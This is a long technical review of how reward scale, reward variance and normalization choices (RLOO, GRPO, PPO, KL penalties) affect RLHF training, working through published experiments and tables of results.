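| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
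|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They trained with RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. They sampled two responses per prompt, kept β at 0.05, trained for six epochs, and repeated each run three times.

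Training with the shrunken model raised the ground-truth reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training with a proxy even worked better than training with ArmoRM, although ArmoRM was the ground-truth reward. The next table gives the correlation between each property of the reward models and the gains after one epoch.

| Property | Correlation with proxy gain | Correlation with ground-truth gain |
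|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.982 | 0.834 |
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | −0.762 | −0.283 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses | −0.933 | −0.507 |
| Average of variance and overall accuracy | 0.676 | 0.940 |

The advantage of the less accurate models did not last. With longer training on a proxy, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell as the policy exploited the proxy's errors. Accurate reward models also typically reached a given ground-truth reward at a lower KL divergence from the initial policy. High variance therefore helps more when training time is short, and accuracy when the developer wants to stay close to the reference policy.

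### What the variance figures measure

Pooled rewards vary because responses to the same prompt get different rewards and because some prompts have higher average rewards than others. By the law of total variance, the total is the average variance within prompts plus the variance of the prompt averages. Razin and colleagues set the total to 1, so their reward variance is in effect the share that lies within prompts, though they don't describe it that way. For ArmoRM, about 26% of the variance is within prompts and the other 74% is between them.

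That larger part has no effect on the optimal policy, and preference data don't determine it, but it does affect the normalization. Suppose there are two prompts with two responses each, and a reward model gives each pair rewards of 1 and −1. The total variance is 1, all of it within prompts. Now add 3 to both rewards on one prompt and subtract 3 from both on the other. The preferences stay the same, but the total variance rises to 10 and the share within prompts falls to 10%. Dividing by the new standard deviation shrinks the gap between each prompt's two responses by a factor of 3.2, so a β of 0.05 acts like 0.16. A low reward variance in the table can therefore reflect arbitrary differences between prompts as well as weak separation of responses. The five trained models had a small penalty that pulls rewards towards an average of zero, which may have limited such differences.

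The same arithmetic helps explain the shrunken model. If ArmoRM's rewards had averaged zero, the normalization would have brought the average variance back to about 0.256, with almost none on the shrunken prompts and about twice that average on the others. The actual average is 0.111, probably because ArmoRM's rewards don't average zero. Multiplying the rewards on half the prompts by 0.001 then moves them close to zero and away from the rest, and this gap adds to the spread used in the normalization.

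The average reward variance is 0.111 and the variance is almost zero on half the prompts, so it must be about 0.222 on the other half, compared with 0.256 for the original ArmoRM. The standard deviation there is therefore only about 7% lower than the original. Where rewards were shrunk, the effective KL coefficient rises from 0.05 to more than 50. The experiment thus left the reward almost intact on half the prompts and nearly eliminated it on the rest, then measured progress on all of them. The paper reports similar trends for other proportions of prompts and other shrinking factors. Shrinking rewards equally on every prompt could not have produced these trends, because the normalization would have restored the original rewards exactly.

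### How much the correlations show

The 0.982 correlation between reward variance and proxy gain is weaker evidence of faster learning than it looks, because both are measured on the same normalized scale. Suppose the policy learned equally well from every reward model, and its responses improved by one within-prompt standard deviation. The measured gain would be about 0.79 for the reward model with the highest variance and 0.56 for the trained model with the lowest. For the shrunken model it would be about 0.24, since rewards on half the prompts can barely rise. Variance would therefore predict proxy gain almost perfectly even if the policy learned equally fast from every model.

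The ground-truth gains don't have this problem, because ArmoRM measures all of them on one scale. But there are very few reward models. The published rank correlations are possible with six models but not with seven, so the ArmoRM run was apparently a baseline and not included in the calculation. With six models, the usual 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.834 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98.

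Variance and accuracy are also hard to separate in this set. Accuracy on the policy's own responses ranks the five trained models in the same order as variance does, and the correlation between the two is above 0.99. Among these five models, this kind of accuracy also predicts the order of the proxy gains perfectly. Its correlations in the table are negative because the set also includes the shrunken model, an artificial model with perfect accuracy and very little variance.

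Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment four times with the smaller Pythia-1B.

| Setting | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and ground-truth gain | Variance plus accuracy and ground-truth gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.982 | 0.834 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' training data | 0.662 | 0.259 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, different ground-truth model | 0.887 | 0.391 | 0.732 |
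| Pythia-1B, different normalization | 0.936 | 0.279 | 0.808 |

The link between variance and ground-truth gain is positive in all five cases, but it is by far the strongest for Pythia-2.8B. The runs share most of their design, so they aren't five independent tests. As the researchers explain, the five trained reward models in the third row had nearly equal variances, between 0.685 and 0.755, so variance could predict little there. Combining variance with accuracy predicts the ground-truth gain better in every row, though only slightly in the third.

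### Equal average variance

The last row of the table is the most useful control for scale. The researchers divided each reward model's rewards by the square root of its average within-prompt variance instead of by the pooled standard deviation, so all the reward models started training with the same average reward variance, 1. They still used the variance from the original normalization as the predictor.

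The old figures' correlation with proxy gain barely changed, from 0.941 to 0.936. If only the average variance in training mattered, they should have stopped predicting anything. Their correlation with ground-truth gain fell from 0.409 to 0.279, but with six reward models that difference could easily be due to chance.

In this run, the shrunken model had the same average variance as the other models, but its variance was about 2 on the untouched prompts and almost 0 on the rest. The rank correlation between the old variance and proxy gain was 0.943, which allows only one swap between neighbours, so the shrunken model still came last or second to last in proxy gain. Its rewards were larger than ArmoRM's on half the prompts, but this did not make up for having almost no reward on the other half.

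The control leaves more than one explanation possible for the five trained models. Their original variances may still reflect a useful property of the rewards, such as how evenly the spread is distributed across prompts. The variances may also be a proxy for accuracy on the policy's own responses, since the two nearly coincide.

### Multiplying every reward

There is less evidence on the effect of multiplying all rewards by a single constant. The paper says that larger rewards left the trends unchanged in preliminary experiments, but gives no figures for those experiments. It also reports that changing β or the learning rate had no noticeable effect on them.

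Multiplying the reward by a constant is equivalent to changing β, except for the effect on gradient size, which Adam nearly cancels in these runs. The results for β and for a constant multiplier are therefore not fully independent, since both experiments test whether the strength of the KL penalty mattered in these short runs. Within the range tried, it made little difference to how the reward models compared.

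A KL coefficient that was too high did make progress extremely slow, and by the same equivalence, rewards that were too small at β = 0.05 would do the same. If a larger β slows training on all six reward models, the correlation between variance and gain may stay the same even though every trained policy ends up closer to the reference policy.

The controlled experiments therefore mainly test per-prompt scale, meaning how the spread of rewards is distributed over prompts. EPIC and STARC detect this kind of change, as the earlier example with one shrunken prompt showed, so the shrunken model's slow progress is not evidence that scale-invariant distances miss something important. The argument for keeping a global constant is still mathematical and assumes a fixed β.

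The results also call for caution because the labels came from a reward model whose preferences are always consistent, unlike those of human labelers, and the policies had at most 2.8 billion parameters. Six epochs are too few to show where each run would settle. No independent group appears to have published a replication of the comparison with shrunken prompts.

### Methods that try to raise the variance

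Later work has mostly used the result to develop new training methods. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) addresses the original paper's open question of how to raise reward variance. It adjusts the rewards from a given reward model, using an algorithm whose running time grows only slightly faster than the number of rewards. It then uses the adjusted rewards in a variant of GRPO, a policy gradient method that scores each response relative to a group of responses to the same prompt.

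*ReDit* (2025) raises reward variance by adding random noise to rewards that take only a few values, such as 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one. It reports faster convergence and better performance, and cites the theorems on reward variance to explain them. But the noise breaks ties between responses, so rankings don't stay fixed.

The theorems also don't explain the improvement, because they concern how much the reward differs between responses, and fresh noise independent of the response adds nothing to that difference. With a plain policy gradient, noise that averages zero leaves the expected update unchanged and makes each estimate less reliable. Any benefit must have another source, such as extra exploration or the way noise interacts with an algorithm that divides rewards by their spread within a group.

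A closer parallel is *p1* (2026), which optimizes system prompts, the standing instructions that a language model receives before a conversation. It separates the variance in reward into differences between system prompts and randomness in the responses under any one prompt. Only the differences between prompts show which one is better.

When system prompts were optimized on ten AIME 2024 problems, one problem at a time, the gain in training reward rose linearly with the variance among prompts. Optimizing on the whole AIME 2024 set did not improve training reward, but optimizing on a single problem with enough variance did. This fits the idea that a large overall spread in reward is useless if the choices being optimized can't affect it. However, the ten problems differed in content and difficulty as well as variance.

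### Correcting for how individual raters use a scale

A different way to change sizes without changing rankings starts from the people who rate the answers. One person may give a good answer 70 out of 100 and a bad one 60, while another gives the same answers 95 and 20. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models each person's score as

score = slope × reward + offset,

where the slope and offset belong to that person. Few people rate enough answers to pin down their own line, so the method pulls each person's estimates towards the population average, and pulls harder when there are fewer ratings.

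Such a line can't reorder any list of responses if its slope is positive. Raj tested the method on ratings from 1,394 participants in PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people from many countries and various language models. One participant had a slightly negative slope, but pair accuracy was 68.34% both with individual lines and with one line for everyone. The individual lines reduced the typical error in predicting a person's scores by 8.58%.

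Raj also reports a small PPO experiment, with Qwen-2.5-7B as the policy and a Skywork reward model. The reward collapsed once the KL divergence reached 1.0 with uncorrected rewards, but did not collapse with corrected ones. At the end of training, a separate judge scored the corrected run 2.16 points higher, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

This looks like direct evidence that reward sizes matter when rankings don't change, but the workshop paper describes the experiment in a single sentence and doesn't explain how lines fitted to individual raters were used to train one policy. The result therefore can't distinguish between two explanations. If all prompts shared one line, the correction only changed the effective KL coefficient, and a different β could have had the same effect. If each prompt used the line fitted to the person who wrote it, the correction changed the reward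 scale for each prompt.

The gain in predicting scores is also a poor guide to the effect on training, because most of it comes from the offsets. Correcting the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and correcting the slopes as well added only about one percentage point to that reduction. An offset shifts all of a person's scores equally, so if one person's line applies to a whole prompt, the offset cancels out of the optimal policy and only the slope can change what the policy learns.

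### Changing the gaps within a prompt

Several methods keep the order of the responses to a prompt but widen some reward gaps and narrow others. Wang and colleagues tested the two steps of their transformation separately. Subtracting a reference reward from the reward of every response to a prompt did not change the results of RLHF, as expected, because this shift does not change the optimal policy. Taking the log-sigmoid without this subtraction did not improve alignment either, so the improvement required both steps.

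All these versions rank the responses to a prompt identically, so the benefit must come from the sizes of the gaps between rewards. It also seems to depend on where the compression begins. Without a reference reward, the log-sigmoid flattens the rewards on some prompts before the policy has learned to give good answers. On other prompts, the rewards never reach the flat part, so the transformation barely changes them.

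*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses a plain sigmoid instead. The reward for a response is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer it to a reference response, averaged over several references. With a single reference, raising the response's score from 0 to 2 above the reference's score adds 0.38 to the reward, while raising it from 2 to 4 above adds only 0.10. The policy therefore gains little reward by raising scores that are already high, where reward hacking is most likely.

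At a fixed β, this method also strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, so every reward gap shrinks at least fourfold. Small gaps around the reference point get an effective KL coefficient of about 4β, and larger gaps get a higher one. Some of the protection against reward hacking could therefore come from the stronger KL penalty rather than the sigmoid's shape. Training on the original rewards divided by four would be a simple control.

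*GOPO* (2026) discards reward sizes and replaces each reward with its rank among the responses sampled for the same prompt. The rationale is that reward models learn from comparisons and are most reliable at ordering responses. Suppose four responses have rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 5. The table shows their advantages, calculated by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, first for the rewards and then for their ranks.

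| Reward | Advantage from rewards | Advantage from ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.62 | −1.34 |
| 0.1 | −0.58 | −0.45 |
| 0.2 | −0.53 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1.73 | 1.34 |

Training on ranks reinforces the third response, although the reward model scores it nearly as low as the first two. But if the reward of 5 is an error, using ranks limits how much it distorts training.

*GOPO* reports better and faster training than GRPO across several tasks, model sizes and reward models. Both methods used the same rankings, so this is good evidence that the gaps between rewards affect the outcome, and that the gaps from ordinary reward models may not be worth keeping. However, training on ranks typically produced larger policy updates, especially with small groups of responses, and used up the KL budget faster. Some of the extra speed may come from these larger updates.

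*RRC* (2026) argues for the opposite approach. Suppose the reward for each response to a prompt equals a × quality + b, with a positive. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation then gives

advantage = (quality − mean quality) / standard deviation of quality.

The constants a and b disappear, but the relative gaps in quality remain and determine how strongly each response affects the update. Replacing the rewards with ranks would distort those gaps.

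The paper applies this to reward models that compare responses instead of scoring them individually. If such a model only compares the sampled responses with each other and never errs, the best of three wins two comparisons whether it is slightly or far better than the others. Comparing each response with a fixed set of other answers can preserve more information. If the three responses beat 2, 3 and 9 of ten fixed answers, the scores show that the third is much better.

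*RRC* assumes that reward gaps are proportional to gaps in true quality, so discarding them loses information. *GOPO* treats reward gaps as unreliable and discarding them as a way to remove noise. Which assumption is right probably depends on the reward model, so a result with one reward model may not hold for another.

Replacing each reward with its percentile among the reference policy's responses, as Balashankar and colleagues propose, would make the experiment with shrunken prompts cleaner. Percentiles depend only on rankings, so ArmoRM and its shrunken copy would become the same reward function. If no two responses tie, the transformed rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance under the reference policy is 1/12, about 0.083, on every prompt. The five trained reward models would then start with equal variance on every prompt, and any remaining differences in how well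 the policy learned from them would have to come from their rankings.

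## Whether training pipelines already normalize scale away

Training code often rescales rewards before the policy learns from them, which can cancel the effect that a reward model's scale has in theory when β is fixed. Whether it does depends on what the method divides the rewards by and whether it divides the KL penalty too, and common methods differ on both.

### One divisor for every prompt

The simplest method, which Razin and colleagues used, is to measure the standard deviation σ of a sample of rewards before training and divide every later reward by it. The objective becomes

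expected reward / σ − β × KL = (1/σ) × (expected reward − βσ × KL),

so the effective KL coefficient on the original reward is βσ. Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies σ by ten, and the policy comes out the same. The ratios between prompts survive, because all prompts share one divisor. Fixed normalization therefore removes the same difference that EPIC and STARC ignore.

Reward whitening does this again for every batch, dividing the rewards by the batch's standard deviation and usually subtracting their mean, so the divisor changes during training. Suppose β is fixed at 0.05 and the standard deviation falls from 2 at the start to 0.5 near the end because the policy's responses have become more alike. The effective coefficient then falls from 0.1 to 0.025. A running average of the spread changes more smoothly. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026), which trains models to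 choose among options about images, keeps 99% of the old estimate at each update and takes 1% from the newest question.

Adaptive β adjusts the KL penalty rather than the rewards. The developer picks a target KL divergence, and the code raises β when the policy's divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below. The original PPO had a similar rule for the divergence between successive policies, which doubled β when the divergence was more than 1.5 times the target and halved it when the divergence was less than the target divided by 1.5. If rewards were ten times as large, such a controller should settle at a β ten times as high.

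But all prompts still share one β, so the reward's scale on each prompt determines how the allowed drift is divided among them. When rewards are small relative to β, drift grows with the square of the reward's standard deviation, so the policy drifts about a millionth as much on a prompt where the standard deviation is 0.001 as on one where it is 1.

### Where the KL penalty enters

PPO pipelines for RLHF usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward, estimate advantages from the result, and then divide the advantages by their standard deviation over the batch. This looks like another way of removing scale, but it divides the penalty too. With s for the divisor, the update follows the gradient of

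(1/s) × (expected reward − β × KL).

Normalizing the advantages after combining the reward with the KL penalty changes the size of the updates but not the target. Multiplying the rewards by ten still has the same effect on the target as dividing β by ten. To cancel reward scale, the code has to normalize the reward before combining it with the penalty.

The same distinction applies when each prompt has its own divisor. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) analyses the case where GRPO divides the KL penalty along with the reward. For rewards of 0 or 1 and a success probability of p, the KL gradient gets an extra weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01. The paper calls this a misweighting, because its intended objective applies the penalty equally to every prompt. But the reward gradient gets the same extra weight, so the balance between reward and penalty on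 each prompt stays the same. A developer who uses β to set how much reward justifies each unit of drift would want to keep that balance.

Dividing the penalty can keep the policy from converging. Close to the optimum, the responses to a prompt have almost equal net rewards. Dividing these small differences by their own standard deviation, which is also small, scales them back up, so the policy can keep overshooting the optimum.

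### GRPO's separate divisor for each prompt

GRPO's formula for a response's advantage is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. In the standard version, which *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) writes out, the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss. The division therefore affects only the reward, and the effective coefficient on each prompt is β times that prompt's own σ.

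Suppose β = 0.05 and there are two prompts, each with two responses that the reference policy gives equally often. The rewards are 1 and −1 on the first prompt and 0.001 and −0.001 on the second, so the standard deviations are 1 and 0.001. The coefficients below use these initial standard deviations.

| What the code divides | Effective coefficient, prompt 1 | Effective coefficient, prompt 2 | Optimal probability of the better response to prompt 2 |
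|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.05 | 51% |
| Reward, by the spread over both prompts | 0.035 | 0.035 | 51% |
| Reward, by each group's spread | 0.05 | 0.00005 | over 99.99% |
| Reward minus penalty, by each group's spread | 0.05 | 0.05 | 51% |

If the rewards are Bradley-Terry log-odds, the reward model predicts that 88% of people would choose the better response to the first prompt and 50.05% would choose the better response to the second. With group normalization, the policy learns to give the better response almost every time on both prompts.

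The reward model is also more likely to get the order wrong when the gap is this small. If its estimate of a gap typically errs by 0.01, the order on the first prompt is safe, but on prompts like the second it is wrong about 42% of the time. An error of that size moves the policy by only a few percentage points without division, but all the way to the wrong answer with group normalization.

The effect is stronger than the table shows, because σ shrinks as the policy favours one response more. With exact gradients and two equally likely responses, if β is below about 1.5, the penalty never balances the normalized reward and the policy keeps moving towards always giving one response. Real groups are finite, so eventually all the samples in a group are the same and the reward contributes no gradient. At β = 0.05, this happens only after the other response's probability has fallen almost to zero.

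GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, so multiplying the rewards on each prompt by a different positive constant doesn't change its advantages, as *ViRA* (2026) proves. Dividing by one number for the whole batch cancels only a constant shared by all prompts. Training with Razin and colleagues' shrunken reward model was slow under RLOO, which does not divide by the group's spread. Under GRPO with a separate KL penalty, that model would give almost the same updates as the original ArmoRM.

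EPIC is therefore too sensitive for such a pipeline, because it counts differences in per-prompt scale that GRPO removes. Correlation computed separately for each prompt ignores these differences, but it still measures more detail than training uses when each group has only two responses. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the group's standard deviation then leaves only the sign of the reward difference, so ranking accuracy on the policy's own responses captures all the reward information that such a run uses.

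### Objections to group normalization

The best-known criticism is that dividing by the group's standard deviation can introduce a difficulty bias. It comes from the 2025 analysis behind Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but skips the division. For rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate on a question. This is largest when p is 50%, so dividing by it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. A question with a 95% success rate gets about 2.3 times the weight of one with a 50% success rate.

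*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that unequal weights can change the direction of the combined update as well as its length. If these two questions have gradients of equal length at right angles, the extra weight turns their sum by about 21 degrees, whereas a single divisor for the batch would leave its direction unchanged.

The bias can also work against the developer's goals. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a trajectory planner like a language model, found that rewards varied more within groups that included unsafe trajectories. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, it gave less weight to the cases that mattered most for safety.

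Dividing by the spread of rewards within a group can also magnify small penalties. *ViRA* considers an agent that zooms into parts of an image and receives a small penalty for each extra zoom. If 12 attempts at a question are all correct and only one used an extra zoom, that attempt's advantage is −3.32, however small the penalty. In a group where half the answers are wrong, each wrong answer gets an advantage of only −1. *ViRA* divides by the spread of the whole batch instead, which keeps the effect of the zoom penalty in proportion to its size.

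Within a prompt, group normalization keeps reward gaps in proportion to gaps in quality, as *RRC* recommends. Between prompts, it does not.

*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) shows, however, that the division lets a model learn from a wider range of questions. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the success rate is p, the signal without the division is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about five times as large at p = 50% as at p = 5%. With the division, the signal is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p), and the ratio drops to 2.3. For learned rewards, the division also means that developers don't have to retune β whenever they switch to a reward model with a different output range.

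If rewards lie between 0 and 1, their standard deviation is at most 0.5, so GRPO's division by it at least doubles the reward's weight against the KL penalty. *Plan-R1* warns that a β chosen with this division in place becomes too strong if the division is removed without other changes, and the penalty then suppresses learning. The paper instead divides by a fixed constant c and reports stable performance over a wide range of values. It argues that c doesn't change which policy is optimal, but this is true only of the reward term, because with a KL penalty the effective coefficient is βc.

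A larger ε would be a milder remedy. *AutoRule* (2025) reports that OpenRLHF, an open-source training library, uses 10⁻⁹, which is far too small to affect a group with a spread of 0.001. An ε of 0.1 would cut that group's advantages to about 1% of their normalized size and leave those of a group with a spread of 1 almost unchanged.

### Groups with no variance

When all the responses in a group get the same reward, their advantages are all zero. This is common when rewards take only two values. At a success rate of 5%, a group of 8 responses has identical rewards about 66% of the time, a group of 16 about 44%, and a group of 64 about 4%.

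Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, ran into this problem when they trained language models to write fast programs. With a reward that required a program to be both correct and fast, around 40–50% of groups could have identical rewards at the start of training. They sampled more programs for each coding problem, which left fewer such groups but also fewer coding problems in each batch.

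Another remedy is to give partial credit. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a small model on 1,758 mathematics problems that it mostly failed. They rewarded correct answers and also gave failed solutions credit for how far they got before the first error, as judged by another model. Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark was 75.7% with the added credit and 75.3% without it, a difference well within the noise of their evaluation.

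Learned reward models rarely give two different responses exactly the same score, so RLHF has fewer groups with no reward spread and more near-ties. Under group normalization, a group with no spread has no effect, but even a slight spread produces full-sized advantages if it exceeds ε.

The effect of normalization also depends on where the KL penalty is applied. If the penalty is separate from the reward, a group with equal rewards is still pulled toward the reference policy with the usual strength. If the code subtracts the penalty from the reward first, the net rewards can differ even when the rewards are equal. Dividing by their spread then scales these small differences up to advantages of the usual size, and the group's entire update goes toward reducing drift from the reference policy.

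### Training without a KL penalty

Without a KL penalty, multiplying the reward by a constant changes only the speed of training, because there is no ratio of reward to β to alter. The Adam optimizer cancels most of that change, and group normalization removes it completely. *CalibForge* (2026), for example, trained a model on command-line tasks with a KL coefficient of 0 and rewards of 1 and −1 normalized within groups of 16, so rewards of 100 and 0 would have given the same advantages.

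*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) describes GRPO without the KL penalty as common practice for rewards that a program can check. But in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without the penalty (β = 0) collapsed on tasks with sparse rewards, and its error rose during training. These models started from scratch and had no reference policy, so the penalty measured how far the model had moved from the policy that generated the current batch.

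Since most RLHF implementations keep the penalty, the claim that scale affects only speed applies mainly to training for mathematics, code and similar tasks.

Even without a KL penalty, per-prompt reward scale can matter if the code does not divide by each group's spread, because prompts with larger reward gaps contribute more to the gradient. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* compared its single running divisor with GRPO's separate divisor for each group in training without a KL penalty. The difference was no larger than the variation between random seeds.

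### Experiments with rescaled rewards

*SetGRPO* (2026) applied four transformations to the rewards, each multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant, and compared the resulting updates for a frozen policy. The updates differed only by rounding error, which confirms that GRPO's normalization cancels such changes. The paper did not train separate policies on the transformed rewards.

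In their July 2026 study, Chambon and colleagues trained models under eight "affine calibrations" and got results that barely differed. The calibrations changed measured run times rather than rewards, so the study isn't the missing test. To judge a program's speed, the researchers compared it with human solutions whose run times they had recorded earlier, when their servers ran at a different speed. They corrected each stored time by multiplying it by one number and adding another. Across the eight versions, the multiplier ranged from 0.595 to 0.720, and the added time from 54 to 49 milliseconds.

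The experiments trained Qwen 2.5 7B with each version under two reward designs. One gave a bonus to correct programs that ranked in the fastest 30% of human solutions, and the other graded correct programs by their speed percentile. Under one fixed scoring rule, the share of programs that were correct and in the fastest 10% ranged from 39.3% to 41.9% for the first design and from 39.1% to 40.3% for the second. Repeated runs with identical settings can differ by 1 to 2.5 points, so the calibration made no clear difference.

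We can learn little about reward scale from these results. In the first design, the possible rewards stayed the same, and the calibration changed only which programs earned the bonus. In the second, it shifted percentiles without multiplying them by a constant. Chambon and colleagues suggest that comparing programs within a batch partly absorbs shifts that affect all of them. Subtracting a mean can absorb such shifts, but it can't remove a change of scale. They did not divide by the group's standard deviation because they worried that a single timing fluctuation could create a small, meaningless difference in reward, which the division would enlarge.

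In a more informative experiment from the same study, incorrect programs always received a reward of −1, and correct programs received more the faster they ran. The researchers narrowed the range of rewards for correct programs, which kept every ranking the same but shrank the reward gaps between slow and fast ones.

| Rewards for correct programs | Correct | Correct and in fastest 50% | Correct and in fastest 30% |
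|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 47.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
| 0.33 to 1 | 47.1% | 21.9% | 10.7% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 46.4% | 21.4% | 10.4% |
| No reward for speed | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |

Halving the gaps removed most of the gain in speed compared with training for correctness alone. The differences are only slightly larger than the usual variation between runs, but they go in the expected direction at every step. GRPO's division would have restored the gaps in any group where all the programs were correct.

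Matrenok and colleagues provide stronger evidence that per-prompt scale matters when the training method preserves it. They wanted models that succeed at least once in k attempts, and proved that this goal has the same optimal policy as ordinary training with the rewards for each prompt multiplied by

k × (1 − p*)^(k−1),

where p* is the optimal policy's success rate on that prompt. At k = 4, the multiplier is about 2.9 where p* is 10%, and 0.004 where it is 90%. Equivalently, one can divide β by the multiplier, so hard prompts get a weak penalty and easy ones a strong one.

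The experiments used A*PO, which fits the policy to the formula for the optimum by regression and doesn't normalize rewards within a group. Correct answers earned a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, so multiplying a prompt's rewards by k didn't change how its answers ranked. Two models were trained on the MATH dataset and tested on the 2026 AIME, a harder mathematics competition. Training with k above 1 usually lowered accuracy somewhat on a single attempt but solved more problems when the model had many attempts. Per-prompt scale therefore affected what the models learned, whereas group normalization in GRPO would have cancelled the same multipliers.

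### What open training code does

Recent runs with open-source libraries handle reward scale in different ways. The next table shows which changes of scale could still affect each of five runs from 2026.

| Training run | Divisor | KL coefficient | Changes of scale that still matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CalibForge*, with the slime library | Group's spread | 0 | None |
| GRPO runs by Matrenok and colleagues | Group's spread | None | None |
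| GRPO in *Target Policy Optimization*, on school mathematics | Group's spread | 0.001 | None |
| *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* | Running spread over all questions | None | Per-prompt scale |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor, with the TRL library | None | 0.001 | Overall and per-prompt scale |

Agnihotri and Kapoor deliberately left out the division because their reward is a calibrated probability that the answer is correct, and they wanted it to affect the gradient on its own scale. They used TRL's GRPO trainer with the Dr. GRPO loss, so pipelines built on the same library can still differ in how they treat reward scale.

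None of these five runs used a reward model trained on human preferences. *AutoRule* is closer to RLHF. It used OpenRLHF for preference learning, and its GRPO version divided the reward by the group's spread and used its own formula to approximate the KL divergence. For runs of this kind, readers can't tell from β alone how strongly the penalty constrains the policy. Two papers can both report β = 0.05, but if only one divides the reward by the group's spread, their effective coefficients can differ a thousandfold when the rewards in a group are nearly equal.

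## Whether reward variance predicts results across published reward models

The controlled experiments used reward models that Razin and colleagues built to differ in variance. A developer usually chooses among published reward models, which also differ in how well they rank responses. High variance can be a drawback if the ranking is inaccurate.

### Four public reward models

Razin and colleagues also tested four public reward models, picked for their varied scores on RewardBench, a public benchmark of ranking accuracy. They used RLOO to train six Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies of about 1 and 3 billion parameters, two of which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. They repeated the experiment with GRPO on three of the policies. Each run made one pass over the prompts, with β at 0.05 and every reward model normalized to the same overall scale. The results for Pythia-1B with RLOO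 were as follows.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Proxy gain | Ground-truth gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.405 | 70.0% | 0.322 | 0.176 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.528 | 70.0% | 0.272 | 0.148 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.544 | 70.5% | 0.457 | 0.173 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.549 | 63.9% | 0.474 | 0.108 |

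The reward model with the lowest variance gave the largest ground-truth gain, though its lead over RM-Tulu is within the noise. The one with the highest variance gave the largest proxy gain and the smallest ground-truth gain.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose we start at the reference policy and slowly lower β from a very high value, so that the optimal policy begins to move. The expected proxy reward then rises at a rate equal to its variance. The expected ground-truth reward rises at a rate equal to the covariance of the two rewards:

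rate for the ground truth = correlation × proxy standard deviation × ground-truth standard deviation.

Doubling the proxy's standard deviation therefore quadruples the rate at which the proxy reward rises but only doubles the rate for the ground-truth reward, and a low correlation between the two rewards can cancel the ground-truth increase. RM-Gemma's standard deviation is 16% larger than GRM-Gemma's. If the rewards followed a normal distribution, RM-Gemma's accuracy of 63.9% and GRM-Gemma's of 70.0% would correspond to correlations with the ground truth of about 0.42 and 0.59. The proxy reward should then rise about 36% faster under RM-Gemma and the ground-truth reward about 16% more slowly. In the actual runs, the proxy gain was 47% larger and the ground-truth gain 39% smaller. The formula predicts both directions correctly but underestimates the ground-truth shortfall, perhaps because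 RM-Gemma's errors are worse on the high-scoring responses that the policy moves towards.

Pythia-1B is not unusual. The published figures are enough to compute a rank correlation between each reward model property and the ground-truth gain for all nine combinations of policy and algorithm.

| Property | Lowest correlation | Median | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | −0.80 | −0.40 | 0 |
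| Accuracy on the policy's responses | −0.21 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses | −0.40 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Average of variance and overall accuracy | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 |
| RewardBench score | −0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Higher variance never went with a higher ground-truth gain in these nine cases. Averaging variance with accuracy, which predicted the gain best in the main controlled experiment, didn't help either. The best predictor was the leaderboard score, which doesn't depend on the policy.

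These correlations are rough. All nine come from the same four reward models, and the researchers chose those models to have very different RewardBench scores, which makes that score look like a better predictor. Some of the gains are also too close to rank. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they range from 0.091 to 0.099, with standard deviations of 0.004 to 0.007 across runs. The poor result for variance depends heavily on RM-Gemma, which had the highest variance and the lowest accuracy for every policy. Without RM-Gemma, the correlation between variance and ground-truth gain is positive in four cases, negative in four and zero in one.

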